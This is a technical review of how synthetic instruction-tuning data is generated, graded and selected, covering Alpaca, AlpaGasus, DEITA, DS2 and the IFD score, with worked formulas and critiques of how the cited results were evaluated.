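# Synthetic instruction-tuning data: model feedback, self-guided selection, and the choice between quality and quantity

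## Instruction tuning, synthetic examples and how results are measured

Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further trains a language model on pairs of instructions and answers so that it learns to carry out requests. People wrote the early collections by hand. Language models now write most instruction-answer pairs, and their output is usually called synthetic data.

Synthetic pairs are cheap but contain many mistakes, so much research goes into improving a dataset before training. In one approach, a stronger model grades, criticises or rewrites each pair. In another, the model being trained, or a small stand-in for it, selects examples based on how well it already predicts them. Both approaches reflect the suspicion that a few thousand good pairs may work better than fifty thousand of mixed quality. That idea gained much of its support from LIMA, a 2023 project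 that tuned a model on about 1,000 hand-picked examples.

### From base model to instruction-following model

A base model is a network that has been pre-trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge body of text. It has learned many facts, but it has not been specifically trained to answer questions. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) gave the base version of OpenAI's GPT-3 written instructions for 119 language tasks. The model usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and didn't stop when it should have. It scored 6.8 out of 100 for word overlap with the reference answers, compared with 39.9 after instruction tuning.

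A training example has three fields: an instruction, an input (often empty) and a response. In one example from the Alpaca dataset, the instruction asks for an English translation of "Bonne chance", the input is empty, and the response is "Good luck." *Unleashing the Power of Data Tsunami* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes how a model trains on these examples. A template wraps the fields in markers that separate the user's part from the assistant's, and a tokenizer splits the result into tokens. The model then predicts each token from the ones before it. Only the response tokens count towards the loss, the number that training reduces; the instruction serves as context.

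For a single pair, with Q for the instruction plus any input and A for an answer of N tokens, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, write the loss as

$$L(A \mid Q) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(a_i \mid Q, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

The loss is the average negative log-probability of the answer tokens, given the instruction and the part of the answer already seen. Qin and colleagues sum the terms instead of averaging them, but the average makes short and long answers easier to compare. Perplexity is the exponential of this average. Suppose a model gives "Good" a probability of 0.5, then "luck" 0.8, then the full stop 0.9. The average loss is about 0.34 and the perplexity about 1.41, as if the model were choosing at each step among 1.41 equally likely tokens. A perplexity of 1 would mean the model predicted every token with certainty.

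The formula has no term for whether an answer is correct, so training raises the probability of any answer in the dataset, right or wrong.

### How models write the pairs

The model that writes, grades or revises the examples is the teacher, and the model that trains on them is the student. *Large Language Models for Data Annotation and Synthesis* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls them the annotator and the learner. One model can fill both roles, as GPT-3 did in *Self-Instruct*.

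Wang and colleagues started from 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written, each with one worked example. At every step, their program drew eight instructions from the growing collection, six written by humans and two by GPT-3, and prompted GPT-3 to continue the list with new ones. GPT-3 then wrote an input and an output for each new instruction, starting with the input for most tasks. That order failed on classification tasks because the inputs leaned towards one label. When asked for sentences to check for grammar errors, for example, GPT-3 mostly wrote grammatical sentences. For classification tasks, the program therefore had GPT-3 list the possible labels first and then write an input for each.

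In the last step, the program filtered the generated data. It added a new instruction only if its word-sequence overlap with every existing one was below 0.7, and it discarded tasks that mentioned images or graphs, exact duplicates, and outputs that repeated the input. This left 52,445 instructions with 82,439 instances. One of the researchers checked 200 of the instructions by hand. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases, but the output was correct and acceptable in only 58%, and every field was sound in 54%.

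*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) started from the same 175 seed tasks but simplified the pipeline and used a different teacher, text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model already tuned to follow instructions. The teacher wrote 52,002 examples for less than $500. The student was LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta with seven billion parameters, and tuning it took three hours on eight graphics processors. In a blind comparison by five of the authors, the student won 90 times and the teacher 89. Because the recipe was cheap and the data public, Alpaca became the standard pool for later work on selection, where a pool is the full collection from which a method picks its training set.

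Most Alpaca instructions are easy. In *WizardLM* (2023), Xu, Sun and colleagues introduced a procedure called Evol-Instruct to make them harder. In each round, a program picks one of six prompts at random for every instruction and sends both to ChatGPT. Five of the prompts make the instruction harder by adding a constraint, broadening or deepening the question, making it more concrete, demanding more steps of reasoning, or attaching a complicated input such as a table or a piece of code. For example, a request to list non-alcoholic drinks might become a request to list ten that contain no caffeine. The sixth prompt asks for a new instruction in the same domain but on a rarer topic. The prompt that adds a constraint allows only 10 to 20 extra words, because the researchers thought a sudden jump to very hard tasks would hurt the student model's ability to generalise.

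ChatGPT also answers each new instruction, and crude rules then remove failed rewrites. A rewrite fails if ChatGPT judges that it adds nothing to the original, if the answer contains "sorry" and is under 80 words long, if the answer contains only punctuation and filler words, or if the instruction copies phrases from the rewriting prompt. Four rounds on Alpaca's 52,000 instructions produced about 250,000 instructions, including the originals, out of a possible 260,000. Vicuna is a LLaMA model trained on 70,000 conversations between real users and ChatGPT, so for a fair comparison the researchers trained their model, WizardLM, on a sample of 70,000 from this set. Human raters preferred WizardLM to Vicuna by 12.4 percentage points on the researchers' own test set and by 3.8 on Vicuna's.

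Harder instructions do not guarantee correct answers, and the starting data had many flaws. *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) prints several Alpaca examples with the grades that ChatGPT gave them. One instruction reads "Design a company logo", and the response is only a placeholder for "no output". A text model cannot draw a logo, a filter for the word "image" does not catch the request, and a student model trained on the pair learns to answer a reasonable request with an empty label. Another instruction asks whether a banana is an animal or a vegetable, and the response is "Animal: No, it's a vegetable."

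In the banana example, the response is garbled but ends on the correct option of the two. ChatGPT gave it 2.0 out of 5 because it misread the response as classifying the banana as an animal. A low score is defensible, but not for that reason. Graders make mistakes like this that can't be detected from the score alone.

### What feedback can do, and who gives it

A model can act on a flawed pair in three ways. It can grade the pair, and a program then keeps or drops it based on the score. It can criticise the pair in writing, which Tan and colleagues describe as pointing out shortcomings or suggesting specific improvements. Or it can rewrite the instruction, the answer or both. Grading can only shrink the pool, while rewriting can fix pairs like the banana example but puts more of the teacher's habits and errors into the data. Criticism has no effect until a model or person acts on it, so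 it is usually a step towards a rewrite.

The student model can also be used to grade examples. An outside grader such as ChatGPT reads the pair and writes a verdict. To grade with the student, a researcher runs the existing pair through it and records how well it predicted the tokens, without having it generate any text. This requires no paid calls to a stronger model, and the score is specific to that student, whereas ChatGPT's grade is the same whichever model will train on the pair. In their survey, Qin and colleagues make a related distinction between quality, the intrinsic worth of an example, and importance, its effect on a given model. Prediction loss is closer to a measure of importance, while an outside grade is meant to measure quality.

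The loss also doesn't measure whether an answer is true. Taori and colleagues report that their tuned model gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, when the capital is Dodoma. If a student model had learned the same error, a training answer that repeated it would probably have a low loss, and the correct answer a high one. A researcher therefore can't decide from the loss alone whether to keep or discard high-loss examples.

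Whatever the source of the scores, a selection method also needs a rule for turning them into a training set. The simplest rule takes the highest-scoring examples until the set reaches a fixed size. The model trained on this set can then be compared with the same base model trained on the whole pool. A more demanding comparison is the random baseline, the same base model trained on an equal number of randomly drawn examples, since a small subset may do well merely because the pool was larger than the task required.

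### How researchers keep score

A request such as "write a travel blog post about Hawaii" has no single correct answer, so researchers mostly use a strong model as a judge to compare two trained models' answers to the same prompt. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, compared such judgments with human votes and found that GPT-4's judgments matched people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

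They also found that the order of the answers affected the verdict. When they swapped two similar answers from the same model, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 24%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) reports that this position bias has become negligible in five newer models, at most 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. But that test used two identical answers, which the 2023 judges already rated as ties, so it does not cover the harder case of answers that are close but different.

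The common remedy is to ask twice, once in each order. Chen and colleagues and Li and colleagues use the same rule. A model wins a prompt if it wins in both orders, or wins in one and ties in the other. Two ties, or one win and one loss, make a tie, and anything else is a loss. Both teams then boil the verdicts down to a winning score:

$$\text{winning score} = \frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{\text{number of test prompts}} + 1$$

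A model with 45 wins, 30 ties and 25 losses on 100 prompts scores (45 − 25)/100 + 1 = 1.20. Scores range from 0 to 2, and a score above 1 means the model won more often than it lost. Ties cancel out, so a rather different model with 20 wins, 80 ties and no losses would also score 1.20.

Some test sets are also small, which the score does not show. If the prompts are a random sample of what users ask, the 45–30–25 record has a standard error of about 0.08. With the same proportions on the 80 prompts of the Vicuna test set, the standard error is about 0.09, so a score of 1.20 is only about two standard errors above a draw. Li and colleagues pool five sets with about 1,000 prompts in all, which reduces the standard error to less than 0.03. These figures do not include errors that the judge makes consistently, which adding prompts does not reduce.

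A model's score in head-to-head comparisons depends on its opponent, so scores from papers that use different opponents are not comparable. AlpacaEval tries to fix this by comparing every model with the same baseline. Both models answer the same 805 instructions, and a GPT-4 judge sees each pair of answers in random order and outputs the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*). The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so a model that matches the baseline gets 50%. A later version adjusts the win rate for answer length.

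The benchmark's baseline has changed over the years, which changes what the scores mean. Li and colleagues list Alpaca at 26.46% against text-davinci-003, the original baseline, while Dubois and colleagues list it at 2.6% against GPT-4 Turbo. The older figure also compares Alpaca with its own teacher, a pairing that Taori and colleagues had scored at 90 to 89. Different prompts and judges turned that near tie into a clear defeat for Alpaca. Tatsu Lab concedes in the documentation for *alpaca eval* that the benchmark's instructions may not represent advanced use and that its judges may favour style over factual accuracy.

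Benchmarks with fixed answers can be scored without a judge. The best known in this literature is MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. For example, one question is about what happens if the Federal Reserve buys bonds in the secondary market, and the correct option is that the money supply will increase. Other benchmarks run a model's code against tests or check whether its numerical answer is correct.

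Judged comparisons and knowledge benchmarks such as MMLU can rank the same models in opposite orders. Chen and colleagues trained a 7B model on about 9,000 of the Alpaca examples, and it beat the model trained on all 52,002 on every judged test set but scored lower on MMLU, 38.78 against 40.86. Li and colleagues raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 26.46% to 34.74% using 5% of Alpaca, while MMLU fell from 41.73 to 36.51.

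Zheng and colleagues attribute this to MMLU's focus on core knowledge and short answers, which means a base model can do well on it even when people find its open-ended replies useless. Their example starts with the bond question, followed by a request for three examples of how the purchases affect daily life. The base model, LLaMA-13B, repeated three times that the money supply increases. The tuned model, Vicuna-13B, produced tidy paragraphs on interest rates, inflation and employment, and GPT-4 chose its answer as the better one, calling it "relevant and accurate". But the paragraph on interest rates wrongly states that the purchases may raise the cost of mortgages and car loans, when buying bonds tends to lower rates.

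## Grading examples with a stronger model and keeping the best

The simplest way to use model feedback is to have a stronger model grade every example and train on those with the highest grades. AlpaGasus, the filter Chen and colleagues built for the Alpaca dataset in 2023, works this way, and later papers on selection routinely compare their methods with it.

### From 52,002 examples to 9,229

The rating prompt has two parts. The first gives ChatGPT the instruction, the input and the response, and asks for feedback on the assistant's performance. The second asks for a score from 0 to 5 on one property, with the number alone on the first line and an explanation underneath. Chen and colleagues chose accuracy. Since ChatGPT writes the score first, it can only use the explanation to justify a score it has already given, which may be one reason for muddled verdicts like the one on the banana.

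A program then keeps every example whose grade reaches a threshold τ:

$$S = \{x \in V : G(x) \ge \tau\}$$

Here V is the pool, G(x) is the grade of example x and S is the training set. The researchers set τ at 4.5 after looking at the distribution of grades, which kept 9,229 of the 52,002 examples (17.75%).

Some of the graded examples suggest that "accuracy" covered more than correctness. A list of non-alcoholic drinks received 4.5 and stayed in the dataset, although it includes milkshakes twice. In Dolly, a dataset of 15,000 human-written pairs that the team also filtered, a correct one-line definition of a bicameral legislature received only 4.0. ChatGPT's comments described the definition as accurate but in need of more information or examples. The threshold therefore removes some short answers that are correct.

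The grades are also coarse, because ChatGPT scored in half-point steps. About 39,000 Alpaca examples received 4.0 or more, and around 30,000 of these, well over half the pool, must have scored exactly 4.0. A researcher who wanted the best 20,000 examples could not select them by grade, because the cutoff would fall among examples tied at 4.0.

### What the smaller set gained and lost

Chen and colleagues trained LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the 9,229 examples, using Alpaca's own training script. GPT-4 compared their answers to 730 prompts from four test sets with those of models trained on all of Alpaca. The filtered models won on all four sets at both sizes. Three people also compared the 13B models on 160 of the prompts, and by majority vote the filtered model had 63 wins, 64 ties and 33 losses. Its winning score was 1.19, where 1 is a draw. The difference is about three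 standard errors, so GPT-4's judgments alone don't explain the advantage.

Training the 7B model on the filtered data took 14 minutes instead of 80, and the estimated cost fell from $27.31 to $4.78. Both models made three passes over their data, so the one trained on filtered data received about 216 updates, compared with about 1,219 for the one trained on full Alpaca. The models therefore differ in the amount of training as well as the quality of their examples.

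Two further experiments varied the size of the training set. In the first, the team lowered the threshold to 4.0, which gave the 39,000-example set. A model trained on it beat the model trained on full Alpaca on two test sets but had no advantage on the other two, and it did worse than the model trained on 9,229 examples. In the second, the team trained models on random subsets of 3,000 and 6,000 of the 9,229 examples. Both did worse than the model trained on all 9,229 on every test set, though about 6,000 examples were enough to match full Alpaca.

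Filtering Alpaca lowered the 7B model's MMLU score by two points and the 13B model's by a similar amount, from 47.89 to 46.12. Filtering doesn't always lower the score, since the 13B model trained on 2,996 filtered Dolly examples scored 46.92, slightly higher than the 46.13 of the one trained on all of Dolly.

The 7B model also did worse at coding than the model trained on all of Alpaca, though it matched or beat that model on 22 of the 29 skills in the WizardLM test set. When the researchers searched Alpaca for the names of four programming languages, they found 718 examples, of which the filter had kept 85. It had cut 88% of the coding examples, compared with 82% of the whole dataset. AlpaGasus grades each example on its own, so it can remove nearly all the examples in a category.

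Changing the grader or the grading criterion mattered less. With Claude 2 as the grader, about 8,000 examples beat full Alpaca on three of the four test sets. When ChatGPT graded helpfulness instead of accuracy, about 2,000 examples were enough for the same result.

### The comparison with random examples

Chen and colleagues also trained a baseline at each model size on about 9,000 randomly chosen Alpaca examples. The filtered models beat the baselines on all four judged test sets and all four benchmarks with fixed answers, but some of the benchmark margins were tiny. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the filtered 7B model scored 12.20% and the baseline 11.59%, a difference of one problem.

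Other teams have repeated the comparison with different pools and students. In *The Harder the Better*, Shang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained newer Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters separately on four datasets: full Alpaca, 2,600 random examples, 2,600 examples from the AlpaGasus set, and 2,600 chosen by their own method, THTB. They measured accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and had a Qwen model judge each student's AlpacaEval answers against those of the student trained on full Alpaca.

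| Student | Measure (%) | Full Alpaca | Random | AlpaGasus | THTB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | MMLU-Pro accuracy | 18.46 | 19.58 | 20.67 | 21.04 |
| 1B | Win rate against full Alpaca | – | 63.98 | 75.65 | 76.52 |
| 3B | MMLU-Pro accuracy | 29.38 | 31.24 | 30.73 | 33.03 |
| 3B | Win rate against full Alpaca | – | 73.42 | 68.57 | 79.63 |
| 8B | MMLU-Pro accuracy | 32.76 | 37.01 | 38.20 | 39.10 |
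| 8B | Win rate against full Alpaca | – | 73.17 | 82.36 | 83.11 |

Shang and colleagues' results only partly support their claim that selection with explicit criteria has a "clear advantage" over random choice. AlpaGasus beat the random sample at 1B and 8B, by wide margins on the judged test, but lost to it on both measures at 3B. The 3B gap on MMLU-Pro is small enough to be noise, but the gap of almost five points in win rate is less likely to be.

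Training on 2,600 random examples beat training on all 52,002 at every model size. One possible reason is that Meta had already instruction-tuned at least the 8B student, so training it on an older model's answers may have made it worse, and more of those answers may have done more harm. Shang and colleagues do not report the models' scores before this training, so it isn't clear that any of the four datasets improved the models.

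THTB came first in all six rows. It drops 80% of the pool with a reward model (a model trained to score answers as people would), then halves the rest twice. The first halving favours instructions that demand higher-level thinking or span several disciplines, and the second favours long or unusual examples. Because THTB filters for quality first, difficulty alone may not explain its results. In a separate test on traditional Chinese medicine, a model trained on 200 hard examples scored 61.82% and one trained on 10,000 simple examples scored 58.79%, a difference of five questions out of 165.

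In *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found that training on the examples ChatGPT graded highest worked less well than training on random ones. They built a strong pool of about 300,000 examples, mostly from conversations with ChatGPT, and a weaker pool of 100,000 from Alpaca, Dolly and two other datasets. For each pool, they had ChatGPT grade only 50,000 random examples, to save money, and trained a 13B LLaMA model on the top 6,000. They tested the models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions on which GPT-4 scores each answer out of 10. With the strong pool, the model trained on the top-graded examples scored 5.61 and the one trained on random examples scored 5.84. With the weaker pool, where a filter should have had more bad examples to remove, the scores were 4.44 and 4.93.

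A fourth comparison mildly favoured grading. *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems* (Pang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) selected 10,000 examples from a pool of 300,000 and averaged scores across five benchmarks. AlpaGasus-style selection scored between 58.1 and 58.7, depending on which model gave the grades. Random selection scored 57.4 over three draws, and the full pool scored 57.7.

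These results suggest that keeping the highest-graded examples usually helps a little, but not reliably. The original paper reported the most consistent advantage, and it used a pool with many plainly broken examples.

### Scoring difficulty and avoiding repetition

An accurate answer to a trivial question may teach a student model little, and so may another near-copy of a good example. Liu and colleagues designed the DEITA method to address both problems. It scores the complexity of the instruction and the quality of the response separately, then leaves out near-duplicates.

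Liu and colleagues first had to deal with the bunching of grades. When they asked ChatGPT to grade responses one at a time, it gave 4.5 to four different versions of an answer that names a book about a political movement in the 1940s. For a finer scale, they had ChatGPT compare versions side by side. They took 2,000 Alpaca examples and used prompts from Evol-Instruct to have ChatGPT make each instruction harder five times in a row. ChatGPT then ranked and scored all six versions, the original and its five rewrites, in one prompt. They trained a 7B LLaMA model to predict these scores, which made it cheap to score a whole pool.

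They repeated the procedure with the responses to measure quality. ChatGPT rewrote each one five times to make it more helpful, relevant, deep, creative or detailed, and they trained a second LLaMA model to predict the resulting scores.

Side-by-side ranking separated the four book answers, giving them scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5. But the higher-scoring versions mostly add description and praise, and the third one drops the first half of the book's title. None gives better evidence that the book exists, so the new scale, though finer, mainly measures elaboration here.

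To select examples, DEITA multiplies the two scores, so an example with 4 for each (a product of 16) ranks above one with 5 and 2 (a product of 10). It then goes down the ranked list and turns each example into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. It adds the example only if its similarity to the closest example already chosen is below 0.9. The paper calls this measure a distance, but it must mean similarity, because a rule that admitted only small distances would collect near-copies and reject anything new.

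On the strong pool, choosing the 6,000 most complex examples gave an MT-Bench score of 6.27 and choosing by quality gave 6.19, against 5.84 for random choice. When Liu and colleagues limited both scorers to the 50,000 examples that ChatGPT had graded, the scores fell to 5.73 and 5.85, no better than random choice, so much of the gain on this pool came from searching all of it. On the weaker pool, both scorers reached 5.29 even with the limit, against 4.93 for random choice. Without the limit, the quality scorer reached 5.67, though choosing the longest responses reached 5.65.

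Selecting examples from the strong pool by complexity, quality and the duplicate check together produced a model that scored 6.46. Human evaluation was less decisive. Four researchers compared responses to 100 prompts, preferring the DEITA model in 34% of cases and the random baseline in 23%, and judging the rest ties. The resulting winning score of 1.11 is only about one and a half standard errors above a draw.

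*#InsTag* (Lu et al., 2023) takes a different approach to complexity and variety. A language model labels each request with tags that describe what the user wants, without a fixed list to choose from. This gives detailed tags but also a lot of clutter, so the researchers merge different spellings ("information_retrieval" and "Information Retrieval"), phrases with the same meaning ("request for information" and "information request"), and tags that tend to occur together ("mathematics" and "math problem").

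The number of tags on an example then measures its complexity. For variety, a program adds an example only if it has at least one tag that the selected set lacks. When Liu and colleagues tested both measures, choosing by tag count scored 6.18 on the strong pool, close to their own complexity scorer, but 4.98 on the weaker one, hardly above random choice. In a separate test of variety, with quality and complexity held roughly constant, the new-tag rule scored 6.10 on the strong pool, the embedding check 6.17 and random choice 5.82. One practical advantage of tags is that people can read them. A researcher who counted the tags before and after filtering Alpaca could have spotted the loss of coding examples without training a model.

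### Errors in the grades and how to correct them

A grader can also be wrong, and Pang and colleagues give examples. In one, the question is which part of Donald Trump's body a gunshot injured in 2024, and the response is that he has not been shot. The grading model gave this response 5 out of 5, but a human gave it 1 because the bullet hit his ear. GPT-4o-mini also gave different scores to three correct percentage calculations, with 1 for "15% of 100 is 15" and 3 for both 15% of 500 and 50% of 300.

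Part of the problem is the prompt, which lists rarity, complexity and informativeness as rating criteria but omits correctness. Smaller graders were also less consistent than GPT-4o-mini, and two of them, an 8B Llama model and a 7B Mistral model, gave a large share of the pool a score of 3.

Pang and colleagues' method, DS2, tries to estimate how often a grader errs without any human grades. It describes the grader with a table of probabilities:

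$$T_{ij} = P(\text{grade} = j \mid \text{true score} = i)$$

A perfect grader would have 1 in every cell where i equals j and 0 elsewhere. The true scores are unknown, so the method compares the grader's scores for similar examples. It assumes that an example and the two examples most similar to it have the same true score, so disagreement among their scores indicates an error. It also assumes that the grader's errors on the three are independent.

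Suppose there are only two scores, good and bad, half the examples are good, and the grader is wrong 20% of the time in either direction. It will call half of all examples good, just as a perfect grader would. But it will call two neighbours both good 34% of the time (0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.2²) and three neighbours all good 26% of the time, whereas both figures would be 50% with a perfect grader. A researcher can calculate the share of good examples and the two error rates from the observed 50%, 34% and 26%, provided that the grader is right more often than wrong.

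The table also gives the number of examples at each grade that are probably misgraded. In the two-score case, this is a fifth of those graded good. DS2 finds the examples whose grades differ most from their neighbours' grades, up to that number, and moves their grades towards the neighbours'. Because so many examples are graded 3, this tends to lower the grades of good examples towards the middle, so a further adjustment limits how many grades change. The method then picks the examples with the highest corrected grades and breaks ties in favour of those least like their neighbours.

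The tie-break seems to matter more than the correction. With GPT-4o-mini as grader, AlpaGasus-style selection averaged 58.1 on the five benchmarks. DS2 without correction, which mainly adds the tie-break, averaged 60.2, and the correction raised this to 61.4. The tie-break also helped more than the correction with the other two graders. That makes sense if grades are coarse, because thousands of examples tie near the top and grades alone can't be used to choose among them.

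Still, the correction helped with every grader, and it raised the Llama grader's result to the level of uncorrected GPT-4o-mini. The method was less dependable with only 1,000 examples. A model trained on 1,000 examples scored by the Llama grader averaged 49.3, below the 50.2 of a model trained on LIMA's hand-picked set. It fell behind because of a truthfulness test, on which it scored 4.4 and the LIMA model scored 32.1.

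Pang and colleagues acknowledge that both assumptions behind the method can fail. Changing one word can make a right answer wrong while barely changing its embedding. If a pool contained both "15% of 500 is 75" and "15% of 500 is 85", the two would be close neighbours with different true scores. Grading errors may not be independent either. A grader that lacks information about an event will probably misgrade every example about it in the same way, so neighbouring examples will have the same wrong grade.

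### Whether better grades mean more useful data

Even a correct grade is useful for selection only if high-graded examples train better models. Ha Xuan, Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *When Audit Quality Fails to Predict Downstream Utility*, tested this link in four African languages (Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba). The two tasks, classifying news by topic and short texts by sentiment, gave eight combinations of task and language. For each combination, a Qwen model wrote labelled examples and a larger Qwen model judged them. Five selection methods each picked 64 examples from the same candidates. The researchers trained a small classifier on each selection plus 64 human-labelled examples and measured its Macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives every class equal weight.

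The researchers' own selector, CoSDA-V2, screens out examples that overlap with test data, give away the label through superficial cues, or fail a consistency check, in which a model rewrites the text to change its topic or sentiment and a classifier should then predict the new label. The judge accepted 90.4% of the labels in the CoSDA-V2 sets, compared with 76.7% when the researchers kept the first 64 candidates. Yet the average Macro-F1 was 0.163 for CoSDA-V2 and 0.167 for the first 64 candidates. An AlpaGasus-style selector had the best result, 0.202, and a DEITA-style one the worst, 0.128, even though its sets were the most varied. Within each combination, the researchers ranked the five methods by label correctness and by Macro-F1, and the correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.04.

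However, the evidence for a general failure is weak. In three of the eight combinations, the classifier had broken down and nearly every method got the same score. The correlation for the methods' overall averages was 0.10 with all eight combinations and 0.50 without those three, but neither is strong evidence with only five methods. The study also used a single random seed, and the interval for the AlpaGasus-style selector's gain over no selection includes zero.

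The AlpaGasus-style selector picks examples by the judge's quality rating, so its sets had the highest ratings, and they also trained the best classifiers. The study is therefore better evidence against strict screening than against quality grades. Ha Xuan and colleagues suggest that the screening removed examples the classifier needed. The Amharic results fit this explanation. Only 33% of Amharic candidates passed the consistency check, compared with 53% to 59% in the other languages, and CoSDA-V2 did worse than no selection on both Amharic tasks. It is unclear whether any of these findings apply to instruction tuning, which has no class labels.

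### A cheaper grader, and an uneven curve

Grading a large pool with a strong model is expensive, and small models grade badly when asked directly. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that a small model can still be useful if researchers read its internal activity instead of its written answer. They gave Qwen3-1.7B a question, a response and a grading prompt, and recorded the numbers its layers produced. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from these numbers whether the much larger DeepSeek-V3 would give the response at least 4 out of 5. They trained a separate probe for each of five aspects, such as logic, factuality and fluency. Most probes needed fewer than 100 training examples per grade.

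On two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and MATH, the probes scored between 72 and 93 on F1, a measure of accuracy out of 100. When the team trained a probe on one set and tested it on the other, the scores fell to between 24 and 63. The paper calls these results comparable, but they are much lower. Anyone using such a probe as a filter should train a new one for each kind of data.

The researchers then tested the probes as filters. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote responses to the questions in GSM8K, MATH and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each response got one point for every aspect on which the probes rated it highly, for a total of 0 to 5. They ranked the responses by total and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the top 10%, then the top 20%, and so on up to the full set. They did the same with DeepSeek-V3's grades and with a random order. The probes' ranking worked about as well as DeepSeek-V3's,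 and both beat random order except at some of the middle subset sizes.

As the training set grew, the student's performance rose, fell and then rose again. The researchers argue that the best responses, which are added first, help the student, that the weaker ones added next hurt its performance, and that the amount of data eventually makes up for them. This is plausible, but the three datasets differ greatly in their share of good responses. DeepSeek-V3 gave full marks for factuality to 83% of the GSM8K responses but only 5% of the GPQA responses. If weak responses cause the dip, it should come late on GSM8K and almost immediately on GPQA, yet the researchers describe a single trend. The student also made eight passes over every subset, so it trained for longer on larger subsets, as well as on more and weaker data.

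## Selection by the student's own losses: the instruction-following difficulty score

A grader such as ChatGPT scores an example without regard to the student, the model that will train on it. In *From Quantity to Quality*, Li and colleagues introduced the instruction-following difficulty (IFD) score, which depends on the student, so that each model could train on the examples it can't yet handle. The score is the student's loss on an answer when it follows its instruction, divided by the loss on the answer alone.

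### Why a high loss is not enough

Taking the examples with the highest loss on the answer is the simplest way to find ones a student hasn't mastered, but it also selects answers that are hard to predict for reasons unrelated to the instruction. A poem has a high loss because its wording is unusual, even when the instruction clearly asks for a poem. Short answers also tend to have a higher loss per token than long ones, since the model has less earlier text to use in predicting each token. Li and colleagues argue that a pre-trained model already has most of the knowledge it needs and mainly has to learn to follow instructions, so a useful score should remove the effect of the text's own difficulty.

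They measure that difficulty by the loss on the answer alone:

$$L(A) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(a_i \mid a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

The score is the loss with the instruction divided by the loss without it:

$$\text{IFD}(Q, A) = \frac{L(A \mid Q)}{L(A)}$$

One Alpaca example asks which emotion the tweet "I'm so frustrated right now!!" expresses, and the answer is "Frustration". With nothing before it, the answer has a loss of 6.593, because almost any word could open a text. After the instruction and the tweet, the loss is 0.601, a ratio of 0.09. The model can already do this task, so the example ranks near the bottom. A short description of the coronavirus has a loss of 0.761 alone and 0.696 after its instruction, a ratio of 0.91. Li and colleagues select examples like this one because they take the small drop in loss as a sign that the model follows the instruction poorly.

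A ratio above 1 means that the instruction made the answer harder to predict. Extra context should normally help, so Li and colleagues conclude that the instruction and answer don't belong together, and they discard the pair. *Quality over Quantity* (2026), which selects training data for the hardware description language Verilog, uses the same cutoff and notes that it needs no tuning. Its quality filter keeps every pair below 1, whereas Li and colleagues keep only the highest scores below 1. Under their rule, a pair that scores 0.99 ranks near the top and one that scores 1.01 is discarded, although the instruction barely changes how predictable the answer is in either case.

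### Two formulas under one name

The score is closely related to pointwise mutual information (PMI), a standard measure of how strongly two things go together. For an instruction and an answer, it is

$$\text{PMI}(Q; A) = \log \frac{P(A \mid Q)}{P(A)} = N\,[L(A) - L(A \mid Q)]$$

The second step holds because each loss is an average negative log-probability over the N tokens of the answer. PMI is positive if the instruction makes the answer more likely and zero if it makes no difference. PMI subtracts one loss from the other, while the original IFD score divides one by the other.

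Several later papers replaced the losses in the ratio with perplexities, which makes the link to PMI exact:

$$\text{IFD}_{\text{ppl}}(Q, A) = \frac{\text{PPL}(A \mid Q)}{\text{PPL}(A)} = \exp\left(L(A \mid Q) - L(A)\right) = \exp\left(-\frac{\text{PMI}(Q; A)}{N}\right)$$

Both formulas give exactly 1 when the two losses are equal, so they discard the same pairs, but they can rank pairs that score below 1 differently. Pair A has a loss of 1.1 with the instruction and 1.0 without it. Both formulas give about 1.1, so both discard it. Pair B has losses of 0.3 with the instruction and 0.4 without it, and pair C has 2.4 and 3.0. The ratio of losses is 0.75 for B and 0.80 for C, so C ranks higher. The perplexity form gives exp(−0.1), or about 0.90, for B and exp(−0.6), or about 0.55, for C, so B ranks higher.

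The formulas disagree because the first measures the proportional fall in loss and the second measures the proportional rise in token probability. The instruction removes a quarter of B's loss but only a fifth of C's, so it helps B more by the first formula. It raises the probability of a typical token from 0.67 to 0.74 in B and from 0.05 to 0.09 in C, so it helps C far more by the second.

The same thing happens with real data. Li and colleagues print both losses for five Alpaca examples, two that their method selects and three that it rejects. The ratios below follow from those losses. (For the poem, the paper prints a score of 0.928, but its own losses give 0.84.)

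| Answer | Loss alone | Loss after instruction | Ratio of losses | Ratio of perplexities | Original verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the coronavirus | 0.761 | 0.696 | 0.91 | 0.94 | Selected |
| Poem about a struggle | 3.970 | 3.337 | 0.84 | 0.53 | Selected |
| Summary of a talk about car maintenance | 1.667 | 0.599 | 0.36 | 0.34 | Rejected |
| "Frustration" | 6.593 | 0.601 | 0.09 | 0.002 | Rejected |
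| Opening sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* | 0.497 | 0.026 | 0.05 | 0.62 | Rejected |

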